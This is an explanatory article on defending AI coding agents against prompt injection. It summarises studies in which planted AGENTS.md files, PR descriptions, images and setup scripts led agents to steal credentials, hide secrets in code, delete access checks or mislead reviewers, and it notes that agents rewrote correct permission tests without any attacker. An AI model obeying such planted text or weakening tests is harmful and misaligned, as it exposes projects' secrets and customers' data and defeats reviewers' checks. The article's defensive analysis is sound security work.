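To check whether the results depended on exact wording, Isbarov and colleagues had a model rephrase two of the attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 20 rephrased versions placed in an instruction file worked, and all 20 placed in a pull request description failed. The test did not cover an attacker who keeps adjusting to the model's refusals. The same two attacks, placed in an instruction file, also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, the credential theft worked even from the description, perhaps because the agent there gives instruction files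 and descriptions the same authority.

Simulated tests can badly underestimate such attacks. Of 14 combinations of attack, task and model that succeeded on real pipelines, the AgentDojo benchmark predicted failure for 10, and two other simulators predicted failure for all 14. Their imitation build machines lacked the places where real ones store credentials. A low attack success rate on a simulated benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a particular pipeline's security.

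*GitInject* tested different models in the same workflow. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the ASSET Research Group changed the harness but kept the same model. To steal the project's secrets, the attacker used a pull request to add an image containing instructions and an AGENTS.md file that pointed to it. During a later, ordinary task, the agent read the secrets and wrote them into the source code in disguised form.

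Claude Sonnet did this in the editors Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code, where every other model the group tried also refused. The group concluded that the harness mattered more than the model. Malwarebytes gives no success rates and mentions no attempt to adapt the attack to the refusals in Claude Code.

The *Ghostcommit* attack ended in an edit to source code, as an attack on an access check would. But Sonnet refused in Claude Code because it recognised that leaking secrets was wrong. An edit that drops one filter from a database query is much harder for a model to recognise as harmful.

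### Filtering what the agent reads

The simplest filter deletes HTML comments and invisible characters before text reaches the model. In the offline replay of live attacks, no model followed an attack after the researchers stripped the HTML comments. The filter also deletes the notes that projects hide for their own agents, so a maintainer might apply it only to text from outsiders. It leaves visible comments in source files, and a text filter would miss the image in *Ghostcommit*.

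Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe a more ambitious filter for code. It cleans a copy of the code for the model and leaves the repository unchanged. A parser first picks out the parts where an attacker could hide something, namely comments, text strings, names, and conspicuous blocks that the program barely uses. The filter then works in three stages, and a part that one stage flags skips the rest:

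1. It searches for phrases that sound like orders to a model, for invisible characters and for other odd formatting.
2. A small local model measures how unexpected each token is, $r_i = -\log q(z_i \mid \text{earlier text})$. The filter scores each part by its most surprising tokens, because a short hostile string would disappear in an average over the whole file.
3. For parts that look natural, the filter neutralises one at a time and checks whether the local model's answer changes.

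The score in the last stage is

$$s_3(n) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi(X), \pi(X^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $\pi(X)$ is the local model's distribution over possible answers for the original input, and $X^{(n)}$ is the input with part $n$ neutralised. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on six families of attack that steer code completion or mislead models that audit code. The filter's average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.80. With the filter, attack success rates fell from 27.1% to 7.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24.1% to 8.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three models are small, and none of the attacks tried to make an agent remove an access check.

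The filter can also damage harmless code. On a set of short Python problems, it reduced the share of correct solutions by 6.2 percentage points. On a test of code completion across a project, the share of exact matches fell from 100% to 67.3% because the filter had changed names and strings. A coding agent could have trouble editing files, because it often quotes the lines to be replaced, and the quoted lines might not match those in the file.

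Attackers who knew how the filter worked reduced its score from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74. Cheng and colleagues call this score F1 in the text but AUROC in the table. It is more likely to be AUROC, because they report an AUROC of 0.82 elsewhere. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The false comment about the gateway would probably pass the first two stages, since it contains no instructions and uses ordinary English. The last stage might flag it, because removing it could well change what the model does with the account condition. But removing a true comment would have the same effect, since useful documentation is supposed to influence the model. A filter that measures influence therefore can't distinguish true comments from false ones.

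### Instruction files from the trusted branch

A harness can avoid loading instructions from an unapproved pull request. The build job checks out the main branch, starts the agent with that branch's instruction files, and supplies the pull request only as material to review. If a stranger's pull request adds an AGENTS.md, the agent receives the file as lines in a diff rather than as instructions.

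Isbarov and colleagues measured a cruder version, which deletes every Markdown file from the pull request's checkout before the agent starts. They tested this and several other settings against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, using the attacks that had worked without any defence. They also gave the agent five reviewing tasks without attacks to measure how much the defences interfered with ordinary reviews. The last column below counts only the four attacks on the reviewer's judgement, which matter most for access checks.

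| Setting | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | Judgement attacks stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Don't store the job's token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Delete Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Serve only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
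| Token, tools and Markdown settings together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| The same three, and trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

Deleting the Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. It also hides legitimate changes to the documentation and leaves other kinds of configuration untouched. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's ready-made workflow supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test attacks through those files, but they warn that the vendor decides which files carry authority and adds more with new releases. A project's own list of dangerous files will therefore go out of date. Starting from the main branch removes the need for a list, provided the harness never searches the pull request's folder.

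The author filter scored perfectly because every attacker in the test was an outsider. It protects the project by denying outsiders automated review, and it can't stop an attack from an instruction file that a maintainer has already merged. A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run of the agent. This blocks an attack if the maintainer refuses the run, but if the maintainer approves it, the agent is as exposed as before.

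### Separating data from control decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that aims to stop hostile text from choosing an agent's actions. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as dates or addresses from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. Hostile text can therefore change an extracted value but cannot add a step to the program.

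Suppose the invoicing company's developer asks such a system to let Sam open invoices. The program might read the failing test and the invoice code, prompt the model, which has no tools, for a corrected function, write that function to the file and run the tests. If a comment in the file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger, the program can't carry it out because it has no step that sends anything.

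However, the false claim about the gateway still leads the model without tools to return a function that lacks the account condition. The program then writes that function to the file, as planned. The developer wanted every tool call, and the harm comes from the function passed as a value.

A policy could forbid the agent to write anything derived from untrusted text, but almost every patch is derived from the repository's text, which is untrusted, so the agent could no longer write code. A narrower policy could require the developer to confirm such a write only when it changes a file that controls access. That would help only if the project's maintainers knew which files those were.

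The design has other drawbacks for programming. Cheng and colleagues class CaMeL among the defences that require retraining a model or redesigning the system around it. A coding agent can also rarely plan its steps in advance, because the file it should open next depends on the output of the last test. The more of these choices the program leaves open, the more the repository's contents can again influence the agent.

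### Tests for requests the server must refuse

The remaining defences work even if the agent believed every planted word. The most direct one is a test that logs in as Tom, requests Maria's invoice and fails if the server sends it:

```python
CASES = [
    ("maria", 200),   # owns invoice 1042
    ("sam",   200),   # works in support
    ("tom",   404),   # another customer
    (None,    401),   # not logged in
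]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("user, expected", CASES)
def test_invoice_1042(client_for, user, expected):
    response = client_for(user).get("/api/invoices/1042")
    assert response.status_code == expected
```

After the agent deletes the account condition, Tom's request returns 200 and the test fails. The agent can't satisfy all four rows by deleting the condition or by restoring it, so it has to write an exception for support staff. Maria's row also guards against a test that passes for the wrong reason. If invoice 1042 didn't exist in the test database, Tom would get a 404 whatever the code did.

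The agent must not be able to edit these tests. As the experiment with repair notes showed, an agent may rewrite a correct permission test even without an attacker. The company could keep the tests in a separate repository to which the agent's credential can't write. A build job would start the pull request's version of the application, send it requests over the network and block the merge if any response was wrong. The pull request must not be able to change the job's definition either, or it could switch the job off. Because the job runs code that a stranger may have written, it should have no access to secrets.

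Letting the agent run the tests helps because a failure at Tom's row corrects its false belief about what the page needs. The agent might then write code that handles only the listed accounts, so the company should keep some test cases, with other customers and invoices, hidden from the agent.

The same method covers the other ways of weakening a check.

| Weakened check | Request that the server must refuse |
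|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | Tom asks for Maria's invoice |
| Widened role | Tom opens a page for administrators |
| Default changed to allow | A user with an unknown role deletes an invoice |
| Skipped signature check | Tom sends a token in which he has replaced his name with Maria's |
| Skipped expiry check | Maria sends last year's token |
| Test-only bypass left active | A visitor without a login opens any private page, on a copy that runs with the live settings |
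| Route moved outside the checking layer | A visitor without a login opens each private address in turn |

The test for the bypass has to run with the live settings, because an ordinary test run turns on the shortcut the test should detect. The Strapi flaw would need a different kind of test, in which a caller without an account searches by a private field and the test passes only if the server rejects the search.

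The main difficulty is covering every combination of address and requester. With 220 addresses, the median in *ABSENTIA*, and four kinds of requester, there would be 880 combinations. A program can send 880 requests quickly, but someone has to decide which ones should succeed. It is easier to list only those and expect a refusal everywhere else. If an agent adds a page for credit notes, for example, the tests fail until a person has specified who may open it.

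The tests can be no better than that person's decisions. If the company wrongly believes that all support staff should see every invoice, the tests will enforce the mistake. They also don't cover invoices whose ownership depends on a condition nobody thought to include, such as an account that two companies share.

### A single place for the access rule

A general-purpose scanner can't know which customer may read which invoice, but a project can write a narrower rule for its own code. Suppose the invoicing company moves its decision about invoices into one function, in a file named `access.py`:

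```python
def invoices_for(user):
    if user.has_role("support"):
        return Invoice.query
    return Invoice.query.filter_by(account_id=user.account_id)
```

The invoice page then calls `invoices_for(current_user).filter_by(id=invoice_id).first_or_404()`. A static rule, which examines the code without running it, rejects any use of `Invoice.query` outside `access.py`. An agent that acts on the gateway comment can no longer remove the check with one easily missed deletion in the invoice page. It would have to break the rule or change `access.py`, and both are easy to notice.

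The rule also helps stop agents from copying insecure code. If an attacker contributes a receipts page that looks up records by number alone, a similar rule for receipts rejects the page before any agent can copy it. A second rule could list every address in the application and fail if any address lacks a login check, unless that address is on a short list of public pages. That should catch cases like the 11 older handlers that an agent left open in one of the applications Deng and colleagues audited.

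Static rules can check whether code calls the right function, but not whether that function makes the right decision. A handwritten database command might get around the rule, as might code that calls the check and ignores the result. Some programs also need an exception because they have a good reason to read everyone's invoices, such as the nightly job that sends payment reminders. An attacker could hide an edit in any of these exceptions, so they belong in the protected files too.

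### Approval by the owner of the access code

A GitHub project can assign owners to particular files and block a merge until one of them approves. The invoicing company would make its security lead the owner of `access.py`, the tests for refused requests, the static rules and the list of public pages. The build jobs, the agents' instruction files and the list of owners need the same protection, because a change to any of them could disable the other defences.

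Owner approval would not have caught the deleted line in the original application, because the account condition was in the ordinary file for the invoice page and the owner of the login and permission code would not have been asked to review the change. Owner approval becomes much more useful after the company has moved the rule into one file. If the owner then has to approve several changes a month instead of several a day, she is also more likely to read them.

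An approval does not prove that anyone read the change. Voss, who writes about software on a personal site, cites a 2024 ICSME conference study of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests were approved without a comment. A silent reviewer may still have read the code carefully. But more commits followed silent approvals than approvals with comments, and in those cases nobody had approved the final version. GitHub can cancel an approval when someone pushes new commits, and a project that relies on owners' approval should switch this on.

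Owners should also not rely on the agent's verdict. When Isbarov and colleagues let the agent advise but not merge, all four attacks on its judgement still led it to report no problems in bad code, so the person making the decision had a misleading review. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that review agents should support human reviewers, not replace them. For the invoice change, the owner should use the code and the tests to work out which requests the server will now accept.

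### Least privilege for the agent and the application

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. In *GitInject*, GitHub's standard checkout step stored the job's token in a file that the agent could read, and one line in the workflow turns this off. Adding that line defeated three of the nine attacks without breaking any of the five honest tasks. Removing the shell commands that the attacks relied on defeated four, but it also broke one honest task that needed the shell.

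Limiting an agent's privileges matters even when the repository looks harmless. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team of an attack meant to take remote control of the developer's computer. The project's setup steps led the agent to run a script that fetched a hostile command from the attacker's server. The command was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could have found it there. It ran with all the developer's privileges, and an agent with fewer privileges would have given the attacker less access.

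None of this prevents an agent from deleting the ownership condition, because an agent that fixes the invoice page must be able to edit that page. Similarly, restricting tools and tokens stopped none of the attacks on judgement in *GitInject*, because the attacker needed the agent to leave something out of its review, which takes no special access. Least privilege can still protect the other controls. The agent's credential should let it propose a change on its own branch, but not merge or approve the change, or edit the tests and rules used to check it. The harness's settings need the same protection.

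The company can also apply the idea to the finished application. Many applications connect to their database with a login that can read every customer's records, and rely on each query to select only the right ones. Row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database, enforces the restriction in the database itself. The application passes the database the current user's account, and a policy hides every invoice that belongs to another account. If the agent deletes the condition from the query, the database still returns nothing to Tom, and he gets the same 404 as before.

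Setting this up takes work. Sam needs a separate policy, and the application must set the account correctly at the start of every request and never carry over the last user's. It must also connect under a database account that the policies apply to, because a table's owner normally bypasses them. An agent could weaken the policy too, so the security lead should own the files that define it. Still, an attacker would have to get two changes past review in two places.

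### Review from the code alone

A reviewing agent can examine the change without the text that misled the coding agent. In the redaction experiment, removing the description, commit messages and code comments restored detection, though it could also cause more false alarms on legitimate changes. The results from *GitInject* show that the reviewer must also start from the main branch's instruction files, because the pull request's versions can contain instructions to overlook certain problems.

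Redaction makes review harder largely because it hides the purpose of the change. When the work began with a request from the company's own developer, the harness can pass that request directly to the reviewer, without the coding agent's account of what it did. That would give the reviewer the purpose of the change, which is to let support staff open invoices. The reviewer could then compare the old and new code and list the access requests that the old code refused and the new code accepts. Sam's request fits the purpose but Tom's doesn't, and the reviewer would not see the claim about the gateway that might make Tom's seem acceptable.

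For a stranger's pull request there is no trusted request to pass on, so a maintainer has to write down what the change should do or accept more false alarms. The reviewer may also share the coding agent's weaknesses, especially if both run on the same model. Let $e$ be the chance that the agent makes the bad edit and $m$ the chance that the reviewer misses it when it happens. The chance that the edit gets through is

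$$P(\text{merged}) = e \times m$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, the result is 2%. These figures are only illustrative. A review that catches 90% of ordinary flaws may have a much higher $m$ here, because flaws that fool a coding agent are likely to fool a similar reviewer. A test that logs in as Tom does not have this weakness, so the company should use the reviewing agent in addition to the tests.

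### Defences against the four routes

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment tested the defence against a comparable route, and "reasoned" means that the entry follows from how the defence works. In the experiments, the attacker's goal was usually theft, bad code completion or a misled reviewer. None of them tested whether the defence stops an agent from deleting an ownership condition.

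| Defence | Direct command | Misleading statement | Planted convention | Copied code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping hidden text | Stops hidden commands (measured) | Only if hidden (reasoned) | Only if hidden (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
| *CodeSentinel* | Catches obvious wording (reasoned) | Unlikely (reasoned) | No, it filters code (reasoned) | Catches many altered names (measured), but not a missing check (reasoned) |
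| Instruction files from the trusted branch only | Stops commands in unmerged instruction files (measured by deleting Markdown files) | No, if it is in code (reasoned) | Stops unmerged rules (measured by deleting Markdown files) | No (reasoned) |
| CaMeL | Stops unplanned tool calls (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | No, if it only changes the patch (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
| Tests for refused requests | Yes, for the requests they cover (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
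| Static rules | Yes, if the edit breaks the pattern (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
| Owner approval | Yes, if the edit touches a protected file and the owner notices (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
| Fewer privileges for the agent | Stops some thefts (measured), but not the edit (reasoned) | Not the edit (reasoned) | Not the edit (reasoned) | Not the edit (reasoned) |
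| Row-level security in the database | Yes, for missing ownership conditions (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
| Review from the code alone | Partly (reasoned) | Partly, for claims aimed at the reviewer (measured) | Partly, with trusted instruction files (reasoned) | Partly (reasoned) |
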